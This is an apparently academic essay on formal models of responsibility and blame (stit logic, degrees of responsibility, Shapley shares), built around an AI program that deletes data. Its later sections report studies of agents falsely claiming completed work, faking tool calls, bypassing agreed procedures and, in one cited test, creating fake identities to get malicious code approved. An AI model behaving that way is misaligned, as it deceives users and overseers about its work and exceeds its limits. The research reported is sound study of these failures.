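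Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues instead that these cases are incoherent, because they need a mechanism that could cause an agent to perform an action it cannot avoid performing. She holds that this conflicts with what it is to act. Stit logic supports her to some extent, since independence prevents one agent from making another see to anything that was not already settled. But her objection does not apply to the version with the script. There the script would itself erase the copy rather than make A act, so only the outcome is unavoidable.

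Peter van Inwagen defends the view that responsibility requires avoidability by distinguishing particular events from general ones. *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (Bentzen, 2009) discusses this defense in connection with Frankfurt's cases. Here the particular event is the loss that A's command caused. If A had held back, the script would have caused a different loss, so A could have prevented this one and can be responsible for it. A could not have prevented the general event of the data being lost in one way or another, and on van Inwagen's view A is not responsible for that.

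Stit logic can represent this by using a different sentence φ, "the data is lost through A's command". A guaranteed φ and could have prevented it by waiting, so A is actively responsible for φ. However, this does not yet make A blameworthy. If the value of a history depends only on whether the data survives, every history has the same value, and A had no obligation to leave the destruction to the script. A is blameworthy only under norms that make destroying the data oneself worse than letting a script destroy it.

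Another option is to drop the requirement. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can still agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require control. A stit logician could likewise keep the branching tree and remove the clause about prevention.

In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's earlier formulas, active causal responsibility is simply [A]φ, so A is responsible for the loss despite the script. C, who was adjusting the office thermostat, is also responsible, because with the Chellas stit every agent sees to whatever is already settled. The passive causal formula, φ ∧ ¬[A]¬φ, is equivalent to φ because φ implies ¬[A]¬φ, so everyone is passively responsible for everything that happens.

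A differs from C in that A's command actually erased the copy. Halpern's definition of an actual cause captures this difference by holding fixed that the script did not run, as it held fixed that Billy did not throw his rock. Stit formulas of this kind do not capture it, because they depend only on which histories a choice leaves open, and neither A's choice nor C's leaves open a history on which the data survives.

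### Leniency towards the blameworthy

Ramírez Abarca admits that the clauses about prevention are lenient on blameworthy agents. To be actively responsible for φ, an agent must have had a choice that guaranteed ¬φ, whereas the deliberative stit requires only that φ was not already settled.

In another of the gambling examples, Nikolai cannot see the coin. He can bet on heads, bet on tails or forfeit, and this time forfeiting means losing. If he forfeits, he knowingly loses, but he could not knowingly have won, so he is not informationally responsible for losing. Ramírez Abarca accepts that some people will object, because Nikolai could have placed a bet that gave him a chance of winning.

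The leniency extends beyond this example. Suppose archiving and waiting each carry a small risk that a hardware fault will destroy the data. A knows the backup is off and deletes the data in order to destroy it. No choice would have guaranteed the data's safety, so A is not responsible for the loss in any of the six ways. A also had no obligation to keep the data safe, since in this logic agents ought to do only what they can guarantee. Modellers can ignore remote faults, as Müller suggests, but they cannot ignore a risk of one in twenty.

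Under the same clauses, careful agents get no credit. Suppose that on h₂ A archives the data, which protects it when B switches off the backup. At m, A had no choice that would have guaranteed a loss, because B might have left the backup on. A is therefore not even passively responsible for the data's safety, and earns no praise for it.

Ramírez Abarca's main reason for the strong clauses is that they make active responsibility imply passive responsibility. But this implication would hold with any clause that the two forms shared, and it already holds in the earlier version, which has no such clauses.

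No single clause suits both active and passive responsibility. For active responsibility, ◇¬φ works because [A]φ already connects the agent with the outcome. With this clause, A is responsible for the loss despite the risk of hardware faults, and gets credit for archiving on h₂. For passive responsibility, the same clause gives φ ∧ ◇¬φ, which does not mention an agent, so C would be passively responsible for the loss on h₄ merely because the loss might not have happened. A formula for passive responsibility has to express what the agent could have done about the outcome, and where nothing is certain, the agent may only have been able to make it less likely.

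## Degrees of responsibility and outcomes with several authors

Ramírez Abarca's six formulas give yes-or-no verdicts that don't depend on the size of a risk. Other authors replace these verdicts with numbers, which can reflect how likely the loss was and how many other people contributed to it.

### How close an action was to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* begins with an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching their vote. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have, yet it would be odd to conclude that no vote contributed to the victory.

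Their degree of responsibility depends on how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the action:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of such changes. If the action is not a cause of the outcome, the degree is 0. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch sides before any one voter becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, no one else has to switch, so each supporter of the winner has degree 1.

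On h₄ the data would have survived if either A had archived it or B had left the backup on. Nothing else needs to change in either case, so A and B each have degree 1. In stit logic neither of them sees to the loss. The results differ because here we hold the other agent's actual choice fixed. C, who was adjusting the thermostat, has degree 0. The degrees are not shares of a whole, since those of A and B add up to 2 and those of the eleven unanimous voters add up to 11/6.

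A's degree of responsibility can depend on which contingencies the modeller allows. Black's script would have erased the live copy if A had held back. If we hold fixed that the script did not run, A's degree is 1. But this relies on a strange contingency in which A holds back and a reliable script fails to respond. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller exclude such contingencies. We must then suppose that Black never installed the script, which is one change, so A's degree falls to 1/2.

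### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. To allow for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

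When A deletes, its degree of responsibility for a loss is 1 if the backup is off and 0 if the backup is on. A's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. A's degree of blame is also 0.1 on h₃, where the data survives. B's degree of blame for switching the backup off equals the probability B assigned to A deleting the data.

The degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Relative to what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure, and relative to the beliefs the doctor would then have had, the degree is high. We can also use what the doctor believes after the death. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have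 treated each of these three states of belief as the relevant one. For A on h₄, the degree of blame is 0.1 if we use its actual beliefs, 1 if it should have checked the setting first, and 1 if we use what it knows after the loss.

These definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the merits of other available actions. Chockler and Halpern say there is no question that Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether his decision was morally reprehensible also depends on what his other options were and what they would have led to.

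### Allowing for the cost of avoiding harm

Suppose Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing, and Tom dies. Bob's choice determined whether Tom lived, but few people would blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce an agent's blameworthiness when the alternative would have required a large sacrifice.

Let δ be the amount by which an action a makes the outcome more likely than an alternative a′ would, or 0 if it doesn't make it more likely. Let c(a) and c(a′) be the costs of the two actions. Then:

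blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The number N must be greater than the cost of any action. The larger it is, the less an agent can excuse itself by pointing to costs. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. For A's deletion, with N = 10:

| Alternative | Rise in the probability of loss | Extra cost of the alternative | Blameworthiness |
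|---|---|---|---|
| archive | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 × 8/10 = 0.08 |
| wait | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 × 10/10 = 0.1 |

A's overall degree is 0.1 whatever archiving costs, because A could have avoided the risk by waiting, which we assume costs nothing. If we instead count the full disk as a cost of 10, then N must be more than 10. With N = 20, the degree is 0.09 compared with archiving and 0.05 compared with waiting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave what counts as a cost partly to the modeller, and they call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective".

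This measure is less lenient than the six formulas, under which A is excused if every option carries some risk of a hardware fault. Suppose that risk is one in twenty whether A archives or waits, and A deletes although it knows the backup is off. Deleting raises the probability of loss from 0.05 to 1, so A's degree of blameworthiness is 0.95 if waiting has no downside.

However, the formula has no term for how bad the outcome is. It assigns the same degree to a one in ten risk to some holiday photographs as to a one in ten risk to a hospital's only records. A test of recklessness could therefore use the formula to measure the risk, but not to decide how much risk is too much.

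For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action only with a default, such as doing nothing, because nobody praises Bob for not shooting Tom, even though he could have. They give more praise for an action that requires a greater sacrifice, and none for an outcome the agent did not intend. On h₂, A gets no praise for archiving, because it did not aim to keep the data safe. Their printed formula for praise seems to contain an error, since the degree can still exceed 1 despite an adjustment meant to prevent this.

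Blame is harder to assign in groups. Suppose fish stocks will collapse unless nearly all the fishermen limit their catch, and none of them does. A fisherman who justifiably expected the others to overfish has a low degree of blameworthiness, because his own restraint would probably have changed nothing. If all of them expected this, their degrees may add up to far less than 1, although together they could easily have saved the stocks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the collective as a single agent, whose degree is close to 1, and then dividing the blame among its members, but they leave the method of division to further research.

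### Before and after the event

In these examples each agent makes a single choice. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) considers agents whose strategies cover several steps. In its example, a robot can water a plant in the morning and in the evening, and it may rain at either time. The paper treats the weather as a second player with its own strategy.

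They distinguish attributing responsibility after the event from anticipating it before. An agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if, under at least one strategy of the environment, the outcome would occur and the agent would be responsible for it. A deletes on both h₃ and h₄ and so anticipates responsibility for the loss on both, but the loss occurs only on h₄, so responsibility for it can be attributed only there.

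De Giacomo and colleagues define three kinds of responsibility:

- **Passive:** the outcome occurs, and the agent had another strategy that would have avoided it, given what the environment's strategy was.
- **Inexcusable passive:** in addition, that other strategy avoids the outcome in every case in which the agent's own strategy does.
- **Active:** the agent's strategy produces the outcome whatever the environment does, and the outcome was not inevitable.

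On h₄, A is inexcusably responsible for the loss, because archiving keeps the data safe whenever deleting does, and also when the backup is off. For a case with an excuse, suppose the plant should get water exactly once, but the robot waters it in the morning and it rains in the evening. With the rain, doing nothing would have been better, so the robot is passively responsible for the failure. But on a dry day, watering would have succeeded and doing nothing would have failed, so the robot has the excuse that it did not know it would rain.

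An investigator usually knows only what happened, not what the environment would have done if the agent had acted differently. Perhaps it would have rained that evening in any case. Or perhaps it would have rained an extra time if the robot had not watered, so that the plant would have got water twice whatever the robot did. Both of these environment strategies fit the observed history, but the robot is passively responsible only under the first. De Giacomo and colleagues hold an agent responsible on a history if it is responsible under at least one strategy that fits that history.

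This rule resolves doubt against the agent, which seems harsh on the robot but suits the hardware-fault case. After A has deleted the data, nobody can find out whether a fault would have struck an archived copy. For A to be responsible, it is enough that no fault would have struck in one possible course of events. A is also inexcusably responsible, because with the backup off, deleting never does better than archiving.

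An agent anticipates inexcusable responsibility exactly when its strategy is not "best-effort", a concept also used in work on computing good strategies. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against at least one. Such strategies always exist, so an agent can always avoid anticipating inexcusable responsibility, though passive responsibility is sometimes unavoidable. A program can check a given strategy, but in the worst case this takes time doubly exponential in the length of the environment's description.

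The test for an excuse does not depend on probabilities. Suppose A cannot wait, and archiving has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the data even when the backup is on. Deleting now does better than archiving in one situation, so it is a best-effort choice. A therefore has an excuse on h₄, although it took a risk of one in ten to avoid a risk of one in a million.

### When nobody is responsible

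An extensive-form game is a tree in which agents move one after another. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) uses such games to model the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court had convicted of murder. The state's Governor could grant him clemency only if a Board recommended it first.

Shi defines two kinds of responsibility. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it occurs and at some point the agent had a strategy that would certainly have prevented it. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if two conditions hold:

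- The agent could guarantee the outcome from the start, and kept that ability throughout.
- One of the agent's choices removed the last possibility of avoiding the outcome.

If the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, the Governor is responsible in both ways for Beach's staying in prison. If the Board refuses, it is responsible for seeing to it that Beach stays in prison, but it is not counterfactually responsible, because it could not have ensured his release.

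The condition about the start distinguishes this definition from the achievement stit. Shi imagines a doctor who has a sure cure, leaves a patient in mortal danger untreated for six days and cures the patient on the seventh. The treatment removes the last possibility of death, but the doctor hardly deserves praise for seeing to the cure, since the patient could have died on any of the first six days. In the deletion example, suppose B switches the backup off and A sees this before deleting. In stit logic, A alone is the author of the loss at that moment. In Shi's sense, neither agent is responsible for seeing to the loss, since neither could guarantee it from the start, but both are counterfactually responsible for it.

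Shi proves that in a game with two agents, somebody is always responsible, in one way or the other, for any outcome that was not inevitable. With three agents this may not hold. In December 2014 a bill came before the Montana legislature that would let the Governor grant clemency without the Board. If the legislature rejects the bill and the Board then refuses to recommend clemency, neither the legislature, the Board nor the Governor could alone have ensured Beach's release at any point. The Board is also not responsible for seeing to his imprisonment, because it could not have guaranteed this if the bill had passed. Shi calls this a responsibility gap, a term that philosophers also use for harms done by machines.

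The legislature is responsible for the gap because, if it had passed the bill, the Governor would have had to decide and would have been responsible for the result. The Board is also responsible, since a recommendation would have had the same effect. There may also be no one responsible for a gap, which creates a gap of the next order, but Shi proves that in a game with n outcomes, no gap remains at order n − 1. This analysis is useful for finding faults in a procedure, but it is less help to Beach, because being responsible for the lack of a responsible party is not the same as being responsible for his imprisonment.

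The two-agent theorem also requires that agents move in turn and see each other's moves. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) describes a coordination problem in which two self-driving cars approach each other on a two-lane road, and neither knows which way the other will swerve. They avoid a crash only if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. Neither car can guarantee either a crash or its avoidance, so if they collide, neither is responsible in either of Shi's two ways.

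### Sharing out an avoidable risk

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) offers a way to divide responsibility when agents act at the same time and chance affects the result. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. A car that brakes can still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. The cars crash if neither stops, and in this case neither brakes.

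To divide the responsibility, suppose the cars commit one at a time to not braking, while any car that has not yet committed does its best to prevent a crash.

| Cars committed to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 |
| car 1 only | 0.6 |
| car 2 only | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

Car 1 raises the probability by 0.48 if it commits first and by 0.8 if it commits second. Its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. Car 2 raises the probability by 0.08 if it commits first and by 0.4 if it commits second, so its degree of responsibility is 0.24. Economists call this average over all orders the Shapley value. Car 1 bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. If car 2 could stop with certainty, its degree of responsibility would be 0.6 and car 1's would be 0.4.

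The two original degrees add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the probability of a crash even if both cars brake, and nobody is responsible for it. Mu and Najib prove that the degrees always add up to the avoidable part of the probability, that agents who contribute equally get equal degrees, and that an agent who contributes nothing gets 0. So if all n fishermen overfish and the stocks collapse, each has a degree of 1/n, whatever he expected the others to do.

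Applying the Shapley value to the earlier cases gives shares where 1/(k + 1) gives degrees of decisiveness:

| Case | 1/(k + 1) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| each voter at 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| each of the winner's voters at 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| A and B on h₄ | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| C on h₄ | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the stit verdicts, the shares of A and B stay the same if B switches the backup off an hour before A deletes.

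The values for h₄ apply if B's strategy was to switch the backup off. If B's strategy was instead to switch it off with probability 0.1, the avoidable probability of loss is 0.1 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 0.05. Mu and Najib's measure is calculated retrospectively from the agents' strategies, not from how chance turned out, so these degrees would be the same on h₃.

Mu and Najib also add degrees of responsibility to a logic for specifying such systems, and show that a program can check its formulas using memory polynomial in the size of the problem. They then let each agent weigh its reward against its share of responsibility, as a car might weigh a quicker journey against its share of responsibility for a likely crash. For certain kinds of goals, they show how to compute combinations of strategies in which no agent has reason to change its own.

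### Demands that conflict

Hiller and colleagues state as axioms what a measure of responsibility should achieve, and investigate which of these axioms can hold at the same time. They give each decision by a group member a value between 0 and 1, then combine the values into the group's responsibility for the outcome.

For the second step, Hiller and colleagues favour subtracting each value from 1, multiplying the results, and subtracting the product from 1. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies four of their axioms for combining values. If an operator twice ignores a warning and keeps a machine running, each time at a 90 per cent risk of disaster, the group's responsibility is 0.9 after the first decision and 0.99 after the second. Repairing the machine later does not lower it.

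The conflict arises in the first step, between three demands on the value of a single decision:

- **Knowledge symmetry:** the same action gets the same value in situations that the agent cannot tell apart.
- **Avoidance:** an agent who takes the only action that leads to a good outcome gets 0, if every action has a certain result.
- **Full contribution:** an agent who takes the only action that leads to a bad outcome gets 1, again if every action has a certain result.

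No measure can satisfy all three. Suppose the first car on the two-lane road has already chosen its side, but the second cannot see which. If the first chose left, left is the second car's only safe choice, so by avoidance the second car gets 0 for going left. If the first chose right, left is the only choice that causes a crash, so by full contribution the second car gets 1 for going left. But the second car cannot tell these situations apart, so by knowledge symmetry the two values must be equal.

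Any two of the demands are compatible, and Hiller and colleagues give a measure for each pair. One measures how far an action raised the guaranteed probability of a bad outcome, but does not satisfy knowledge symmetry. Another measures risk, defined as the most by which the action might fall short of the best available choice. The second car scores 1 on this measure whichever way it swerves, so it cannot avoid responsibility. The third measures negligence by subtracting the risk the agent could not avoid from the risk it took. The car then scores 0 either way, even if it causes the crash.

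The difference also appears when a driver meets a deer. If swerving succeeds with probability 0.4 and driving straight on is safe only if the deer moves, the risk is 0.6 for swerving and 0.4 for driving on. Negligence is 0.2 for swerving and 0 for driving on. None of these measures assigns probabilities to what other people will do. Hiller and colleagues think such probabilities are very hard to assess objectively, and they don't want agents to excuse themselves by citing what they expected others to do, as the fishermen could.

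The deletion example does not produce the contradiction, because archiving is safe whatever B does. But full contribution and knowledge symmetry are together too strong for it. Suppose B set the backup an hour earlier and A cannot see the setting. If the backup is off, deleting is the only action that loses the data, so it must get 1 by full contribution. By knowledge symmetry, it must also get 1 if the backup is on, even if backups are off only one time in a million. Hiller and colleagues are reluctant to give up knowledge symmetry, and suggest weakening the other two demands so that they apply only when the results are the same in every situation the agent considers possible. Deleting then has to get 1 only if A knows that the backup is off, and a measure can give a small risk a small value.

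## Whether artificial systems act and intend

Every formula and measure of responsibility so far has assumed that A can archive, delete or wait. But A is a program, and if it is deterministic, its code, memory and input at midnight together determine what it does. In the example, they determine that it deletes. Only h₃ and h₄ then pass through m, and A's only choice contains both.

This changes the stit verdicts. An agent with a single choice sees only to what is already settled, so A never deliberatively sees to anything. A could not have guaranteed that the data was safe, so none of Ramírez Abarca's six formulas holds of A on h₄, and A's part in the loss is no greater than an inanimate object's. Because A is certain to delete the data, B now guarantees the loss by switching the backup off. B could have prevented the loss by leaving the backup on, and is therefore actively responsible.

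If the whole world is deterministic, nobody, including B, has a choice in this sense. Whether people's actions are determined is an open question about physics, but determinism is easier to check in a program because an engineer can restore a saved copy of A, give it the same input and watch it delete again.

### Where a program's alternatives could come from

Many AI systems are partly random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure draws one. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the procedure should always pick the most likely token, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) that even this is not deterministic in practice. If a draw at m can produce "archive", "delete" or "wait", all six histories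 are open again.

Such a draw probably does not give A a choice. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues require every policy to be a deterministic function. For random behaviour, they let the function read a private random seed, which is part of the background conditions. A stit modeller could likewise assign the draw to nature, and A would again have a single choice. If the software generated the seed an hour before midnight, the result would already be settled at m.

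Sampling also makes ability depend on temperature, which seems irrelevant to it. Raising the temperature slightly above zero would give A the ability to archive, and lowering it back to zero would remove that ability, even though A's goals and information stayed the same. A random draw also falls short of the authorship that *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* describes.

We can instead look for alternatives by describing A in less detail. Suppose the state at m includes only what an operator sees: a full disk, a pending request to free space, and three available commands. Many machine states fit this description, and some of them lead to archiving. In a tree of such coarse states, three branches leave m, even though each underlying machine state has only one successor.

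These branches may represent only the modeller's ignorance, whereas historical possibility does not depend on what anyone knows. They are also too easy to obtain, since a script that always deletes fits the operator's description as well as A does, and so would count as able to archive. One could rule this out by requiring that the program would take each branch in some machine state that fits the description. The description may then leave out A's memory and exact input, but not its code.

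That requirement concerns what A would do if its input were different. Suppose A archives whenever a request includes the words "keep the data" and otherwise deletes. Archiving is something A does in response to some requests, even if the request it received made deletion certain. Causal influence models require no more than this. Their decision variable has several values, and their definition of intention compares A's policy with other policies, whether or not A was free to adopt any of them.

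An advantage of this approach is that investigators can test it by rerunning the program. But it does not establish that A could have protected the data at m with the input it had, which Ramírez Abarca's formulas require. It resembles the analysis of ability as "she would succeed if she tried", which Kearl and Wallace reject for people. It also changes the owner's complaint that A should have archived into a complaint that a better program would have archived given that input.

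This account is still the most useful of the three for artificial agents, because its claims are testable and hold when the temperature changes. Anyone who adopts it should treat the three rows of A's stit table as a list of what the program does under various conditions, not as evidence that it chooses freely.

### Text, tool calls and effects

It can be hard to establish which action a language-model agent performed. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called a harness, passes some of this text to the user. When the text is a tool call, the harness executes the command and returns the result to the model. The claim "A deleted the live copy" could therefore rest on three kinds of evidence.

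| Evidence | In the deletion example | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Text that describes an action | A writes "I have deleted the live copy" | the message |
| Executed tool call | the harness sends A's delete command | the harness's log |
| Effect in the world | the live copy is gone | the disk |

Happ(A:delete, erased) requires both the tool call and its effect, since a refused command is only an attempt. If A writes that the deletion is done without making the call, it has not even attempted to delete, though it has performed the different action of telling the operator something false.

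An agent's log is good evidence of its actions only if the agent cannot tamper with it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (cited in Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*).

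### Claiming work that was not done

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Smyth and colleagues cite it among the studies confirming that models claim to have taken actions they never took. They report that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

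To measure how common such claims still are, Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's working context, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating. They counted a file as opened if a tool's output included at least one line found only in that file. Another language model then compared this record with what each model had written about its review.

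In 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The incomplete runs divided as follows:

- In 52.8 per cent, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In 27.5 per cent, it did not mention the gap.
- In 19.6 per cent, it admitted that the review was incomplete.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released after the training against false claims, explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4 per cent of their incomplete runs. Agents that made these false claims missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file.

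Repeated runs also provide evidence about whether a model could have acted otherwise. Eleven of the twelve models opened every file in some of their runs, so on at least some tasks they could have opened the files they left unopened. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not open every file in any of its 40 runs. The percentages should not be applied to everyday use, because the researchers made the tasks demanding enough to produce the behaviour and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus.

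Records of real work contain similar cases. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. In one, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had searched the text of the test files without running them. In another, it wrote that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contains no push command. The researchers used a language model to check each claim against the log, and it classified 35.3 per cent of the claims as unsupported. They draw no conclusion from this figure because the model agreed poorly with a human coder and was too lenient towards the agents.

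*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58 per cent of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. This is a share of complaints, not of all reports, and it leaves out false reports that no developer noticed.

### Claims about effects

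Other studies compare an agent's message with the state of the world instead of with the log. In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its quota of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Advani calls it a false success when, for example, an airline agent writes that it has refunded 686 dollars but the database contains no refund. False successes made up 45 per cent of failures in airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Since most conversations succeeded, false successes were about 6 per cent of all conversations.

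Advani identified false successes by looking for confident closing messages in conversations that ended with the wrong database state, so the method might also count cases where the agent did make the refund but got another part of the task wrong. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5 per cent of the labels in a sample, which suggests such cases are not common. Language models were much worse at detecting false successes. None of the five models that Advani tried as judges scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success.

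Some false claims arise because the agent lacks information. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. This behaviour depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure. Agents that received an error message reported it honestly. If the storage system silently ignores A's command, A's report that it has deleted the copy is false, but it may be an honest mistake. This excuse is weaker for an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened, since its context contains the record of its tool calls.

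### Acting against a stated plan

Agents also write down their plans, which researchers can compare with the log. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of the planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. But departing from a plan was not a fault in itself. Developers were no more likely to correct the work afterwards, and reading the code before changing it may give an agent good reasons to do something else.

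Plans have more time to fail in long tasks. *CivBench* (2026) tests agents on the strategy game Civilization VI and checks whether they carry out their stated commitments within ten turns. Scores ranged from 48.2 to 65.8 per cent, with half credit for partial execution. The benchmark does not distinguish an agent that forgot a commitment from one that sensibly dropped it when the game changed.

A plan can predict an agent's action much better when the agent acts immediately. In the auctions studied in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), language models usually stated an amount before bidding, and that amount correlated with the bid at 0.97 to 0.99. Their mistakes came from choosing bad plans rather than from failing to follow them. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with CivBench, but the contrast fits Bratman's distinction between intending to do something now and intending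 to do it later.

Agents can also agree to a procedure and then ignore it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six older models to open files one at a time and not to use scripts or other agents. Under the default wording, no model complied in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then bypassed it all ten times. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose to about 75 per cent, so the models had been able to comply. Shin also claims that training that rewards text without observing behaviour makes such gaps inevitable, but the experiments support the narrower conclusion that these models often took a shortcut when one was available.

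The gap between stated commitment and action can be much smaller. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models broke a policy under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. They had expressed strong commitment to the policy in every run, so asking them beforehand would not have revealed in which runs they would break it.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that are defective from the start because the agent will no longer be running when they are due. Suppose A promises at six to free the space at midnight, but its process will end at seven. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, A intends to free the space only if it believes that some action of its own will do so. So either A has a false belief about itself, or its promise does not express an intention.

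### What an intention would require

None of this evidence establishes that an agent meant to mislead anyone. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming so that it requires no inference about intent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses words such as "belief" and "commitment" for measured behaviour and internal representations, and warns that they are not evidence of intentionality. Whether we can attribute intentions to these agents depends on what an intention is. Philosophers give four main answers, and they disagree even about whether A intended to free the space.

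| Position | Decisive condition | Did A intend to free the space? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention needs a mind | Bel, Pref and Intend describe the states of a conscious subject | no |
| A functional role is enough | A has states that work as beliefs and goals, and they led it to delete | yes, if it has such states |
| Behaviour under intervention is enough | A stops deleting if the space is guaranteed to be free anyway | yes, if it passes the test |
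| There can be agency without intention | Happ(A:delete, free) is true, and A adapts to its environment | A acted, whether or not it intended anything |

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argues for the most demanding answer in a dispute about corporations. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* explains that he attributes intrinsic intentionality only to beings with conscious minds, because intentions literally reside in such minds. Anything else has only "as if" intentionality, meaning that we describe it by analogy with people or choose to treat it as if it had intentions, as the law often does. On this view, A's true formulas about belief and preference are useful descriptions, but they do not give A an intention.

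A related argument concerns where A's goals come from. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts two senses of "agent". In computer science, an agent is anything that maps what it perceives to actions, and its goals come from outside. Philosophers typically require an agent to set its own goals after deliberation. A's designers supplied its table of values, so A is an agent only in the computer science sense.

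The argument from consciousness is hard to assess because nobody can say exactly what consciousness is. Spiegel finds no evidence that any AI system has a first-person perspective, but complains that philosophers who rule this out rarely give compelling arguments. The argument about goals seems to rule out some human intentions too, since people do not choose their need for food but can still intend to cook. Artificial agents can also adopt new goals, which nobody gave them, in order to achieve the ones they were given. The typology mentions a test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to get malicious code approved, though it treats this only as anecdotal evidence of such goals.

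Enactivists, who explain minds in terms of the organisation of living things, set stricter conditions. In the typology's summary, an agent must produce its own boundary, have norms that come from the conditions of its own survival, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to current language models and conclude that they are not agents. A would also fail, because its operators decide which processes belong to it and its values do not depend on its continued existence. Formal models cannot settle this dispute because they assume a list of agents from the start.

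On Christian List's functional definition, an intentional agent has some states that represent how things are and others that represent how it would like them to be, and it interacts with its environment on the basis of both. His main examples are organisations such as firms and courts. He argues that they really are agents, because the social sciences could not make sense of their behaviour without attributing goals to them. His definition does not depend on what an agent is made of, so electronic systems can qualify. Leonard Dung characterises agency as a combination of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

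Velasquez objects that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. This objection is weaker when applied to software and its designers, because no designer decided to delete the data. A more serious difficulty is finding the states that play the required role. An agent's written plans are obvious candidates, but neither its task list nor its prose plan can simply be treated as what it intends. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the two from the same sessions and found little overlap, with an average score of 0.275 on a scale where 1 is an exact match. They suggest that a task list sets out the whole job early on, while a prose plan covers the next few steps.

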